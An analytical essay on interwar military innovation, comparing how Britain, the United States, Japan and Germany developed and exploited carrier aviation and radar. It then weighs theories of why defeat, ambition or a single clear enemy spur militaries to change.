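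Captain Joseph Reeves, a gunnery expert who had run the college's tactics department, took command of the fleet's aircraft squadrons in October 1925. He was surprised to learn that Langley had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once. The crew then developed the deck park, the crash barrier and specialised teams of deckhands in coloured jerseys. By February 1926 the ship could keep 16 aircraft in the air, and a year later 22. In April 1928 Langley sailed for Hawaii with 42 on board. In January 1929 the much larger Saratoga launched 83 aircraft in a mock raid on the Panama Canal during a Fleet Problem, one of the navy's annual exercises.

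Rear Admiral William Moffett protected Reeves in Washington. He ran the Bureau of Aeronautics, which Congress had created in 1921, until his death in 1933. The bureau drew up the navy's aviation budget, set the requirements for new aircraft and controlled pilot training, so it could pay every year for dull but necessary items such as engine starters and arresting gear. A law of the mid-1920s required carrier captains to be aviators, which gave young pilots a reason to stay. Moffett also lobbied Congress and backed popular films, among them *Hell Divers* (1931). By then the American and British navies had stopped sharing secrets, and according to *The Angled Deck*, a British recollection, a black strip across the bottom of the screen hid the arresting wires. British airmen first learned of dive-bombing from the film.

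In the US Navy's Fleet Problem exercises of the early 1930s, carriers fought mock duels, and the one that struck first repeatedly won. This led the Americans to develop the scout bomber, an aircraft that could both find an enemy carrier and bomb it.

Wildenberg concludes that all the pieces were in place when war came. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, is more sceptical, pointing out that official reports on the Fleet Problems treated the carriers' successes cautiously, that the navy still planned around battleships, and that as late as 1939 Admiral Ernest King warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Van Tol finds it puzzling that the War College apparently ran no war games in the 1930s on using several carriers together. The battles of 1942 mostly support Jones, because the Americans knew how to launch a powerful strike from one carrier but not how to coordinate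 several.

### Did being first leave Britain with the wrong ships?

Britain built or converted its first carriers before anyone understood how carriers should be designed, and it could not afford to replace them. Van Tol says this locked the navy into learning "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". If he is right, the carrier is good evidence for the strong claim that inventing a technology can itself be a handicap.

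British designers had seen the problem. After Eagle's poor trials they gave Furious and her half-sisters Courageous and Glorious a second hangar and a small second flight deck forward, so that aircraft could take off from two decks at once. Wildenberg calls this a failed innovation. The Americans avoided it partly because the British had stopped sharing information with them. Japan, which had kept in closer contact with Britain, put several flight decks on its first two large carriers, Akagi and Kaga, and had to rebuild both in the mid-1930s. The immature design therefore set back a close follower as well as the inventor.

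Langley is the best evidence that ships were not the main obstacle. She was a slow, converted coal carrier with no technical advantage over Argus, but Reeves raised her air group to 42 aircraft, mostly by changing how her crew worked. A British captain who wanted to try the same would have needed more aircraft, which the RAF did not want to supply, and pilots willing to accept more crashes. Divided control therefore explains more of the British failure than the ships do, although lack of money made both problems worse. The United States also had some luck. Without the Washington Treaty, which let it convert them to carriers, it would have completed Saratoga and Lexington as battlecruisers. In 1927 a board recommended five small carriers of a design that proved unsatisfactory, but the navy built only one.

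These judgements deserve somewhat less weight because much of the research has one sponsor, Marshall's Office of Net Assessment. The office did much to make Britain a cautionary example. It also commissioned the study that van Tol's article condenses, and van Tol had worked there.

### How Japan came to mass its carriers

Japan's navy controlled its own aircraft and gave its airmen their own department and career path. It also had more money than the size of Japan's economy would suggest. *Military Transformation as a Competitive Systemic Process* (O'Neil, 2003) estimates that the American economy was about seven times as large as Japan's, yet the two countries put roughly equal resources into defence for most of the interwar period.

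Japan's contribution was to use many carriers as a single force. Operations over China in the late 1930s convinced naval leaders that winning control of the air took large numbers of aircraft at once, so they had to concentrate the carriers, although they knew that an enemy who found one would find them all. At the end of 1940 the navy introduced a box formation, in which carriers sailed close together and combined their strikes and their defending fighters. In April 1941 it put its carrier divisions under one command, the First Air Fleet. Six of the fleet's carriers attacked Pearl Harbor that December with about 350 aircraft in two waves.

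Japan could combine aircraft from several carriers in one strike, which largely cancelled the American advantage in aircraft per ship. If each carrier sent 21 attackers, four could send 84 together. The American navy had no equivalent in 1941. Japanese strikes were also better coordinated, and Jones judges that Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots.

The Japanese had two serious weaknesses. Their carriers had no scouting squadrons, so they relied on a few floatplanes from cruisers to find the enemy. Their pilot training was also too narrow and slow to easily replace the elite crews of 1941.

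At Midway, on 4 June 1942, both the box formation and the neglect of scouting hurt Japan. American dive-bombers set three of its four carriers on fire within three minutes, while crews were fuelling and arming the aircraft that filled their hangars. The fourth burned that afternoon. Wildenberg credits American doctrine, and he has a good argument. The deck park made room for a second squadron of dive-bombers on each carrier, and without Enterprise's second squadron the Americans could not have hit three carriers at once.

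But chance, not doctrine, brought the dive-bombers from Enterprise and Yorktown over the Japanese carriers at the same moment. Wildenberg himself calls the timing extremely fortuitous. Hornet's two dive-bomber squadrons never found the carriers, and the torpedo squadrons attacked separately and lost nearly all their aircraft. American codebreakers had also told Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander in the Pacific, where to expect the Japanese attack. American doctrine made a heavy strike possible, but its success also owed a lot to luck and intelligence.

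### Taranto and the case for the British

Britain invented the aircraft carrier and was also the first to use it against an enemy fleet. On the night of 11 November 1940, more than a year before Pearl Harbor, 21 Swordfish aircraft from the carrier Illustrious put half of Italy's battle fleet out of action in Taranto harbour. Britain lost two aircraft, with one officer killed and three men captured. In March 1941, off Cape Matapan in Greece, carrier aircraft disabled manoeuvring Italian warships so that British battleships could catch and sink them. Italy lost three heavy cruisers.

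The raid on Taranto was a remarkable success for a small force, and it shows that British naval airmen understood the carrier strike well enough. But it was close to the limit of what one British carrier could do, and Japan sent more than sixteen times as many aircraft to Hawaii. British naval leaders were also slow to learn from Taranto. Admiral Sir Reginald Bacon acknowledged the raid in a 1941 book but still described the aeroplane's role as auxiliary.

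British carriers also had a different job. Their designers expected them to fight in narrow waters such as the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based bombers, and so gave the newer ones armoured flight decks. The weight of the armour reduced the number of aircraft they could carry. When Japanese suicide pilots hit British carriers in 1945, the ships were back in full operation within hours, which American carriers could not match. Accepting fewer aircraft in exchange for protection was reasonable for the Mediterranean but a poor choice for the Pacific, where American admirals thought the British ships lacked striking power.

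By then the British depended heavily on the United States. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) reports that only twelve of the 124 British carrier aircraft in one attack on oil installations in Sumatra in January 1945 were British-made. The American training scheme was supplying 44 per cent of the Royal Navy's pilots by November 1944. The navy also adopted American carrier tactics from 1943, and took about a year to learn them.

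### Japan or the United States?

Both countries count as exploiters, in different ways. Japan was the first to change the outcome of campaigns with a massed carrier force. Its attack on Pearl Harbor crippled the American battle line and helped protect Japan's conquests in South-East Asia over the following months. The United States used its carriers to change the balance of power permanently. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996) ranks the Japanese as the most perceptive of the three navies about air power at sea and the British as the least, but adds that all three underestimated it and differed only in degree. Even Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, kept his battleships back at Midway for the decisive gun battle he still hoped for.

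American industrial capacity is also a strong explanation. By the end of October 1942 only three of the navy's five first-line carriers were still afloat. By the end of the war American yards had built 17 large carriers, 8 light carriers and 77 small escort carriers. Japan could not have matched this output, whatever its doctrine. But wartime output doesn't explain the American victory at Midway, where all three American carriers had been built before Pearl Harbor.

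The US Navy also had to work out how to use its new ships. At Santa Cruz in October 1942 it lost Hornet, and Enterprise suffered heavy damage, partly because the American carriers fought singly or in loose pairs and controlled their defending fighters poorly. The navy collected reports from the battles, and in mid-1943 it issued common instructions that let carriers from different groups work together without special training. By early 1944 its fast carrier force could keep a continuous flow of aircraft over a target. Japan had massed its carriers first, but it could not replace its pilots or revise its methods as quickly.

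The American success fits poorly with the view that new weapons favour the challenger. The Washington Treaty allowed the United States a battle fleet as large as Britain's, so it was already one of the two leading naval powers when it overtook Britain, the carrier's inventor. Japan better fits the usual idea of an ambitious challenger, but it lost the war.

The Royal Navy continued to invent carrier technology after the war, including the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing aid, which together let carriers operate jets. The US Navy adopted all three within a few years, and Hone and colleagues conclude that the Americans gained most from them because they could afford carriers large enough to make full use of them.

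## Who gained most from radar?

Britain gained most from radar in 1940, although Germany had technically better sets. The United States then took the lead in microwave radar, largely because Britain gave it the key component. Britain built the first working air defence based on radar in the same decade that it neglected its tanks and carrier aircraft, so a general inability to use new weapons can't explain those failures. Britain exploited radar successfully, but whether it also invented radar is hard to settle.

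### An invention with several beginnings

Heinrich Hertz, a physicist in Karlsruhe, discovered in 1886–87 that objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer of Düsseldorf built a device that sent out radio waves and picked up their reflection from passing objects. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) recounts that he tried it on a barge in the Rhine. Hülsmeyer offered it to shipping lines as a way to prevent collisions. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2015), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reports that their representatives were impressed but did not buy it. Capital was scarce, and ships could already communicate by wireless.

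By the early 1930s researchers in four countries were working on radar. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Robert Page built a pulsed set in late 1934 that detected a moving aircraft a mile away. A pulsed set sends short bursts of radio waves and picks up their echoes between bursts, and the delay gives the distance. In Germany, Rudolf Kühnhold of the navy's signals research division suggested in 1933 that radio waves might locate ships, and his firm GEMA had a pulsed technique by 1935. By 1936 the Japanese army had found a way to detect passing aircraft.

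The British arrived at radar by accident. In January 1935 a committee under the chemist Henry Tizard met to look for ways to get warning of bombers. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, investigated a "death ray" for the committee and found that it would need far too much power. But his staff remembered that Post Office engineers had once noticed a radio beam bouncing off an aircraft. His colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote a plan for a line of detection stations, and a test that February succeeded. Air Vice-Marshal Hugh Dowding, who oversaw research for the RAF, immediately provided £12,300.

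### Better sets in Germany, better use in Britain

The German Freya early-warning radar worked at a wavelength of 2.4 metres, and the Würzburg, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, worked at about 50 centimetres. Shorter waves allow smaller aerials and a narrower beam, which locates a target more precisely. The Würzburg could measure a target's height as well as its distance and direction. Chain Home, the British network, used wavelengths of 10 to 13 metres, and engineers already thought it obsolete when the war began.

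Britain's Chain Home had a longer range than Germany's Freya. *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (Redhead, 2001) puts Chain Home's range at about 150 miles (240 kilometres) against aircraft at 15,000 feet. Brow says the German sets had the longer range, but he gives Freya only 40 to 75 kilometres, depending on the target's height.

Germany's larger problem was organisation. The navy kept Freya secret from the air force until July 1938. When the air force's commander, Hermann Göring, protested, the navy told him the air force could invent its own radar. The air force ordered some Freyas anyway, but treated them as a way to use fewer ground observers and sent their reports through the observers' communications network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, and no central staff combined the reports. On the second day of the war,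 German radar picked up British bombers on their way to Wilhelmshaven, but German fighters took off only as the bombers were heading home.

The British had spent two years working out how to turn radar readings into interceptions. In August 1936 Tizard and Dowding, by then the head of the new Fighter Command, began experiments at Biggin Hill airfield to see how close ground controllers could bring a fighter to a bomber. They expected to need a few months, but the experiments went on until 1938 because reports from different sources contradicted each other and the procedures for sorting them and passing them on were inadequate. Dowding insisted that officers and civilian scientists work side by side. In the summer exercises of 1939, scientists in the control rooms noticed that plotters often lost track of a raid as it passed from one section to the next, and they recommended making one officer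 responsible for continuity.

The result became known as the Dowding system. Chain Home crews detected aircraft and reported them by land line to the filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters. Staff there compared readings from several stations, discarded those that looked wrong and worked out the raid's position, height, direction and size. They passed this to the operations rooms of the command's regional groups and sectors. The group chose the squadrons, and a sector controller directed them by radio until the pilots could see the enemy. A report could travel from a station to a sector in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles in that time, a small part of Chain Home's range.

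The main benefit was that Dowding did not have to keep fighters in the air on patrol. Aircraft took off only when a raid was close, which let pilots recover between fights, according to the RAF Benevolent Fund. The system also let him cover the whole country with a limited force. When the Luftwaffe sent bombers from Norway and Denmark against north-east England, expecting weak defences, radar crews detected them in time for the northern squadrons to get into position, according to Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*. Haynes, a popular publisher, says that RAF fighters typically intercepted 30 per cent of the time in the Battle of France, without such a system, and that rates above 90 per cent were not uncommon by the end of the Battle of Britain. The two campaigns differed in other ways, so radar and control can't account for the entire gap.

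German mistakes helped the British. The Luftwaffe attacked radar stations in August 1940 but soon gave up, because the British repaired them quickly and had mobile replacements. Its attacks on airfields did more harm, but on 7 September it switched to London, which gave the RAF time to recover. Brow adds that the Germans misjudged Chain Home partly because their own radar was better. Before the war, General Wolfgang Martini sent aircraft to listen for British signals. In one account his receivers missed the signals, and in another they picked them up but he could not believe anyone would use a 12-metre wavelength for radar.

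The system was nearly useless at night, when a pilot could not see a bomber even if a controller brought him close. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. New ground radars for guiding a single fighter, and a better radar set aboard the fighter, cut the number to 47 that spring.

The British army did much worse with the same science. According to the historian Louis Brown, the War Office wanted scientists to do as they were told and did not want them working closely with officers. It ordered radars to aim anti-aircraft guns, but nobody worked out how to connect the two, so crews improvised links during the Battle of Britain. In autumn 1940 the guns fired more than 6,000 shells for every aircraft they destroyed. By spring 1942 the figure had fallen to 1,830, after a team of scientists found a way to turn radar readings into smooth tracks for the gunners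 and better equipment arrived. The difference between the two services suggests that how they worked with scientists mattered more than anything they shared as British institutions.

### What Britain gave away in 1940

Engineers knew that radar would work better at microwave wavelengths of about 10 centimetres. Airborne sets that used longer waves could not form a narrow beam, so echoes from the ground drowned out the echo from any aircraft beyond a certain distance. But nobody in the British radar programme could generate enough power at such short wavelengths.

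The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a vacuum tube in which a magnetic field makes electrons circle a central cathode. As they pass cavities in a copper block, the electrons build up a strong radio signal. John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, settled the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. When they first ran it, on 21 February 1940, it produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres.

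Others had built cavity magnetrons before Randall and Boot, who probably knew nothing of this work. Redhead lists a four-cavity tube that A. L. Samuel of Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States submitted for a patent in 1934, a Soviet tube of 1936–37 that produced 300 watts, and one that the Japan Radio Company had running at 500 watts by 1939, which was more powerful than Birmingham's first tube. In Randall and Boot's design, the copper block formed the outer wall of the tube, which made it easier to cool and allowed a smaller gap between the magnet's poles. Engineers at the General Electric Company in London then used very short, high-voltage pulses and a better cathode, which they owed partly to a French tube that reached them on 8 May 1940, two days before Germany attacked France. By August their tubes gave about 10,000 watts.

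Early in 1940, Tizard proposed that Britain disclose its military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for help with technology and production. Winston Churchill approved a mission to do this on 9 August. Its members took a magnetron to Washington and showed it on 19 September in the apartment of Alfred Loomis, who chaired an American government committee on microwaves. At a Bell laboratory on 6 October, it produced about five times the power of the tubes in an existing American radar, at more than four times the frequency. The Bell experts whom the British met that week included Samuel, who had designed his own magnetron six years earlier.

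The mission also advised the Americans to set up a central laboratory staffed mainly by civilian scientists. They did so at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the Radiation Laboratory developed 150 radar systems during the war. Britain's two commercial manufacturers had made 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941, while American firms and one in Montreal had made well over a million by the end of the war.

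Britain therefore gave up a lead of some value. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Loomis thought the magnetron put the Americans two years ahead, and that the Americans were getting "infinitely more" than they could give. MIT News traces MIT's rise as a major federally funded research university to the mission, so some of the peacetime benefit went to America. In return, Britain gained factories that German bombers could not reach and a second large research effort working on the same problems. The Allies eventually had microwave sets better than any German radar.

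The bargain was probably a good one. The secret was unlikely to last, since engineers in three other countries had already made similar tubes, and the Germans took a magnetron from a crashed British bomber in February 1943. Britain also gave its lead to a future ally, though in September 1940 the United States was still neutral and nobody could be sure it would become one.

American forces also had to learn how to use radar. On 7 December 1941 an army set on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft heading for Pearl Harbor when they were nearly 150 miles away. Its operators tracked them for almost half an hour and reported them to an information centre meant to work like the British control rooms. Only two people were on duty there, and the senior one, who had stood a single watch before, took the aircraft for American bombers and passed nothing on. In 1942 the US Navy suffered heavy losses in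 night battles off Guadalcanal although it had more and better radar than the Japanese. In January 1943 it adopted the combat information centre, where staff aboard ship combined radar readings with other reports, and this helped it win decisively at night in the Surigao Strait in October 1944.

### The Yagi antenna and Japan's late start

Japan invented one of radar's most useful components but hardly used it before 1945. In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi of Tohoku Imperial University patented a simple directional aerial, the type later used on rooftops to receive television. IEEE AESS, an engineers' society, repeats the claim that his colleague Shintaro Uda was the real inventor. The Japan Patent Office's *Hidetsugu Yagi* says that people in Japan did not understand the aerial's value, while firms in Europe and North America put it into production. According to the antenna researcher Gentei Sato in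 *The Radioscientist* (1991), the Japanese put it to practical use only twice before 1945, for radio links to offshore islands.

Sato writes that the Japanese army learned of the Yagi antenna's use abroad after taking Singapore in February 1942. British troops had destroyed their radars, leaving only five metal poles. *The authenticity of the "Newman" notebook* (Usami, 2001) recounts that a Japanese officer found a British radar operator's notebook in a wastebasket and that his colleagues could not make sense of the word "Yagi" in it. They had to ask prisoners, who explained that it referred to a Japanese invention.

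The Japanese navy had started a crash radar programme only in August 1941, partly because it misunderstood the Battle of Cape Matapan. British ships had surprised an Italian squadron there at night that March, and the Japanese credited the victory to radar alone, not knowing that British codebreakers had warned of the Italian sortie. No Japanese ship at Midway had radar, not even the carrier Soryu, whose captain, Ryusaku Yanagimoto, had said before the war that Japan could not fight without it. At the end of the war Japanese radar was about as good as Britain's had been in 1940.

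The Office of the Secretary of Defense study blames the high command's indifference and the separate, sometimes incompatible programmes of the army and navy. It also suggests that Japan and Germany neglected radar because their armed forces favoured the offensive and saw radar as defensive. The naval historians David Evans and Mark Peattie consider this explanation possible for Japan but impossible to prove. Shortages may have mattered as much. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 per cent of the researchers that the Americans thought a full radar programme needed.

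### How long did the British advantage last?

Brow puts the British advantage in early-warning radar at "approximately nine months in 1940". He compared Britain and Germany on four variables, which he also applied to atomic weapons and stealth aircraft.

- **Political context.** Britain feared a repeat of the German air raids of the First World War, so its engineers had a definite problem to solve. Germany had no equivalent aim for radar.
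- **Science, industry and resources.** Germany was ahead. An index of military and industrial capability gives it 17.1 per cent of the world total in 1940 and Britain 9.4 per cent. But radar was cheap, and all the British equipment in place by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.
- **Security.** Both countries hid their work well, and neither understood the other's.
- **Systemic integration**, meaning how well a state fits a technology into its forces and procedures. Britain was far ahead, and Brow thinks this decided the outcome.

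He concludes that the advantage was more strategic than technological. That seems right, but it undermines the nine-month figure. The figure is supposed to cover the Battle of Britain, which lasted only about four months, and the end of a battle doesn't show that the loser has caught up. Germany sometimes used radar well. On 18 December 1939, its Freya radar gave enough warning for German fighters to destroy more than half of a force of 24 British bombers. But Germany didn't put its warning network, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944, more than four years after Britain had a working system. If integration was the real advantage, the lag was closer to four years, though Britain had less use for its lead once the Luftwaffe stopped coming in large numbers.

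### Was Britain the inventor?

Radar gives little support to the claim that rivals often overtake inventors. If Hülsmeyer's device is the invention, Germany invented radar and Britain profited from it, but nobody did much with the device for thirty years, so Germany hardly had a lead to lose. If the invention is the pulsed set that can find an aircraft, several countries reached it at about the same time, so there was no single inventor to overtake.

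A third choice is to count the Dowding system as the invention, since a technique can be an invention too. Britain then invented the system, fielded it first and won with it, which is a clear counterexample to the claim. But the system consists largely of organisation and procedure, which are what separate exploitation from invention. If the successful way of using a weapon counts as the invention, the inventor will nearly always have won.

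The second choice fits the evidence best, and it makes radar a poor test of whether inventors lose. Radar is a much better test of whether organisation matters, because Britain, Germany and the United States all had working sets by 1940, but only Britain had built a system to act on what the sets detected.

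## Does defeat, ambition or a weak starting position make a state a better exploiter?

With tanks, carriers and radar, the states that organised themselves best around the new weapon gained most from it in the early years. It is harder to say why some states do this. The popular explanation, that losers and challengers badly want change while leaders are comfortable, fits some countries much better than others. Germany fits almost perfectly, because in 1919 it had just lost a war, wanted to overturn the peace settlement and would soon have hardly any old equipment to defend. But the US Navy remade itself without having lost anything, and several states that lost badly learned little or learned the wrong thing. Having one clear enemy to plan against holds up better as an explanation than defeat or ambition, though France had one and was still defeated.

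### Who makes a military change?

Militaries have good reasons to distrust new ideas. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* point out that most militaries go years without a reliable test of their weapons or methods, although a mistake in war can destroy them in days. An agreed doctrine holds units together in combat, so officers may prefer a poor doctrine to none.

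Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argues that threat overcomes this reluctance. When the balance of power shifts against a state, its civilian leaders become alarmed and intervene in military planning. They lack the knowledge to write a doctrine themselves, so they depend on "mavericks", officers who agree that change is necessary (summarised in Small Wars Journal, 2025). When the threat is low, civilians leave the military alone and little changes. Posen tested this on three countries between the world wars. Hitler intervened in Germany, and ministers intervened in Britain to build up air defence. In France, where politicians stayed out, the army settled on the defensive doctrine of the Maginot Line, a belt of forts along the German border.

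Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that Posen mistook something that speeds up change for its cause. Civilians rarely control promotion, so officers can formally accept an order to innovate and resist it in practice. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take up counterinsurgency in the early 1960s, but it changed little. Mavericks don't help much either, because their colleagues distrust them. Billy Mitchell, an American airman who campaigned publicly for air power in the 1920s, mostly hardened resistance to his ideas. In Rosen's account, peacetime change begins when respected senior officers see that the security environment has shifted. They work out a new "theory of victory", an explanation of how to win the next war, and turn it into specific tasks. Then they create a path to high rank for the young officers who master those tasks.

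Posen and Rosen disagree directly about British air defence. Posen has very good evidence in Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence from March 1936, who bought more fighters than the RAF had asked for, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. Rosen answers that the RAF had already developed the command, communications and warning arrangements that made radar easy to absorb. He is right, since London's air defences had combined observers, telephone lines and a central plotting room as early as 1918. But good control rooms would have been of little use without enough fighters, and civilians partly decided how many the RAF had.

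Posen's German case has held up less well. It relies on Guderian as the maverick, and Pöhlmann has since shown how much that image depends on Guderian's own memoirs. The army had also been debating the size of its tank formations for more than three years when Hitler took office in January 1933, and he brought money and urgency to a project it had already begun.

Rosen's best case, the US Navy, also has a weakness. Moffett gave young aviators a career, as the theory requires, but Congress passed the law that only aviators could command carriers. Civilians can therefore sometimes open careers, and they can also close them, as the British government did when it put naval aircraft under the RAF.

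Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, argues that shifts in the balance of power explain why a military changes at all, while struggles inside it explain what form the change takes. Posen and Rosen disagree less than their readers usually suppose. Posen found that balance-of-power theory explained his cases only slightly better than theories of organisation did, and Rosen accepted that changes in the security environment set off the innovations he studied. Gallo's own evidence counts against Posen's stronger claim that civilians must intervene. The US Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, only once in wartime, and Kennedy's attempt was the one notable case of civilians trying to force a new doctrine on it. But the US Army was rich and faced a dangerous rival for most of that period, so its record is weak evidence of how a poor or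 complacent army behaves.

### Defeat

The German army's study of the First World War is the best argument that defeat motivates a state to learn. In December 1919 General Hans von Seeckt, who headed the army's disguised general staff, ordered a review of the whole war, which eventually occupied more than 400 officers in 57 committees. He asked them which situations nobody had foreseen before 1914, how well prewar ideas had worked in those situations, what guidelines the army had developed for new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved. Their work contributed to the 1921 regulation on combined-arms fighting. The British army did not set up a comparable committee until 1932.

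Defeat also let Seeckt choose his officers. Versailles allowed him only 4,000, so he could pick them from a much larger number, and he favoured men with staff training. He hid a group of airmen among them, some of whom later set up a secret flying school in Russia.

But the German army didn't have to admit that the enemy had beaten it in the field to carry out the review. Many German officers blamed the collapse at home, and the new regulation kept the infiltration tactics of 1917–18 because they had worked. The French army, which had won, also issued a new doctrine in 1921. A commission of thirteen officers wrote down the methods of 1918: massed artillery, strict timetables and short infantry advances under central control. When another commission revised the manual in 1936, it concluded that technical progress had not changed the essential rules. Victory had given great prestige to the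 men who wrote those rules. Posen blames absent politicians for the French failure, which is compatible with that prestige also having played a part.

The other famous example is Prussia, whose army Napoleon's forces routed at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Much of the rest of the army surrendered within weeks. The king appointed a commission under Gerhard von Scharnhorst, which dismissed some 200 officers, opened commissions to educated commoners and adopted French ideas such as mixed formations and skirmishing infantry. By 1813 Prussia could fight Napoleon again with a much larger army. The recovery took about seven years, while Krepinevich estimates that Europe's other major armies needed at least a decade to compete with Napoleon's.

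Scharnhorst had been urging reform before the war and had founded a society of officers to discuss it. The defeat helped him by removing the men who stood in his way. The effect also faded. Two of the leading reformers resigned in 1819, four years after Waterloo. Moltke and Roon made their changes in the 1860s, after some 45 years without a major war, so even in Prussia defeat was not necessary for innovation. Seeckt's officers belonged to the same military tradition and knew Scharnhorst's story well, so the two best examples of defeat leading to innovation are less independent than they look.

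Other defeated armies drew the wrong lesson. After Austria lost to France in 1859, its commanders concluded that French bayonet charges had decided the war and trained their infantry to attack the same way. In 1866 Prussian soldiers with needle-guns inflicted heavy losses on the attacking columns, and at Königgrätz the Austrians lost almost five times as many men as the Prussians.

France after 1871 is an even harder case, because it had several motives at once. It had lost a war, wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, and had one obvious enemy. It introduced a real general staff, a war college and wider conscription. Yet in August 1914 its infantry attacked in the open against machine guns and artillery, and about 27,000 French soldiers died in one day.

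Egypt responded differently to its military defeats in 1956 and 1967. The 1956 war ended in a diplomatic triumph for President Nasser, and he left his friend Abdel Hakim Amer in command of the armed forces despite their poor performance. In June 1967 Israel destroyed the Egyptian air force in a day. Nasser then removed Amer, promoted more professional officers and conscripted educated men who could operate Soviet missiles. In October 1973 the Egyptians crossed the Suez Canal and held off Israeli tanks and aircraft for days.

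The Israelis had meanwhile reacted to victory in two ways. *Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND briefing for the US Army, recounts that in 1956 an Israeli armoured brigade attacked early, against orders, and took most of central Sinai in a day. The chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, had been sceptical of tanks but now argued for more of them. After the even greater victory of 1967, planners came to expect massive frontal tank battles and neglected the other arms. Egyptian and Syrian missiles in 1973 led the Israelis to correct this, and by 1982 they had fifteen independent artillery brigades, up from none in 1973.

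Israel eventually won the 1973 war, so a serious scare was enough to make it a better exploiter. Isaacson and colleagues say only that past failure may help, and cite Rosen's judgement that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Defeat seems to help most when reformers are already in place and the old leadership loses control.

### Ambition

A revisionist state, one that wants to change the existing distribution of territory or power, expects to use force, so it needs an army that is ready to fight. The Strategy Bridge adds that an aggressor can more easily decide what to build because it chooses its enemies. Hitler wanted quick conquests on the continent, so the German air force built dive-bombers, medium bombers and short-range fighters to clear the way for the army.

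This clarity left Germany with an air force equipped for Hitler's first campaigns but not for his later aims. In 1940 the Messerschmitt 109 fighter carried too little fuel to stay long over England, and Germany had put its money into medium bombers instead of heavy ones. Britain, which wanted to keep what it had, built the better air defence.

Italy is the clearest evidence that ambition isn't enough. Mussolini openly wanted a Mediterranean empire, but his army entered the war with large numbers of tiny, thinly armoured tanks. In the winter of 1940–41, a British and Commonwealth force of about 36,000 men captured some 130,000 of his soldiers in Egypt and Libya. Italy's weak industry explains part of this, but Japan also had a small economy and its navy did far better.

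In Germany, ambition is hard to separate from defeat. The officers of the 1920s wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles long before Hitler came to power, because Germany had lost the war. We therefore can't tell from the German case alone whether defeat or ambition made a state better at exploiting new military technology.

### One enemy or three

Krepinevich gives expectations about the next war more weight than any other motive. He argues in The National Interest that a military's picture of its likely enemies determines whether and when it fully exploits a revolution in warfare. Between the wars, the Royal Navy had to prepare for a war against a major European power, small wars in the empire, and a war against Japan. The American and Japanese navies each saw the other as by far its most serious challenger and organised for a single Pacific war. He thinks this focus explains part of their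 lead in carrier aviation.

Planners preparing for a war across the Pacific had one large, stable problem to solve. Their fleets would fight far from most land bases, so they had to bring as much air power with them as they could. British designers had no such certainty, and the armoured decks they chose for the Mediterranean were poorly suited to the Pacific.

The benefit came without good knowledge of the enemy. According to Rosen, American intelligence about the Japanese navy was weak, and the planners worked from geography, US commitments in the Pacific and war games. The US Marine Corps prepared for island landings in the same way. Major Earl Ellis wrote a plan in 1921 for seizing Japanese-held islands, and the Marines later learned from another country's defeat by studying Britain's failed landing at Gallipoli in 1915.

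Britain provides the best test, because it had a clear enemy in one field and several in others. In 1934 a government committee named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy", and RAF fighter planners could concentrate on German bombers coming from the east. The army still had to think about India, the Middle East and the continent. During the 1930s Britain built an excellent air defence and a confused tank force. Differences in funding complicate the comparison, since the air force got far more of the new money than the army did. But the government allocated that money according to where it saw the danger.

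France's experience suggests that focusing on one enemy helps a military only if it also guesses roughly how that enemy will fight, or can recover from a wrong guess. The French army had planned against Germany since 1918, with far more certainty about its likely enemy than the British had, and it prepared thoroughly for an attack through Belgium. When the main attack came through the Ardennes, the French could not adjust in time. Krepinevich similarly advises states that can't identify a future opponent to keep enough flexibility and resources to adapt once they can.

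### The incumbent's stake

An incumbent has more to lose from change than a challenger has, a theme of *War Made New* by the military historian Max Boot. The New York Sun's review of the book, *The Difference Between Victory and Defeat*, summarises his warning that dominant nations often have to discard the weapons that made them supreme.

The incentives of individual officers explain much of the difficulty. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can work at another, as the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out, but a combat officer has one employer and usually can't change countries. Anything that shrinks his branch threatens his livelihood. Officers also grow loyal to the weapons that brought their last great success, such as horses, tanks or piloted fighters.

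Battleship officers in every large navy had all these reasons to resist the carrier. The interwar naval treaties left Britain and the United States with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine, and all three countries laid down new battleships in the late 1930s. Attachment to the battleship therefore can't explain why the British fell behind the other two.

An American naval officer could move to carriers without losing his seniority. Moffett had commanded a battleship before he took over naval aviation, and in 1922 he qualified as an aviation observer, which took less training than becoming a pilot. Other senior officers followed him into flying. Ernest King got his pilot's wings at 48 and William Halsey at 52, and both became leading admirals of the Pacific war. A British officer who made the same move would have entered a force that the navy shared with the RAF. Rosen counts British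 carrier aviation as a failed innovation because it had no secure route to promotion.

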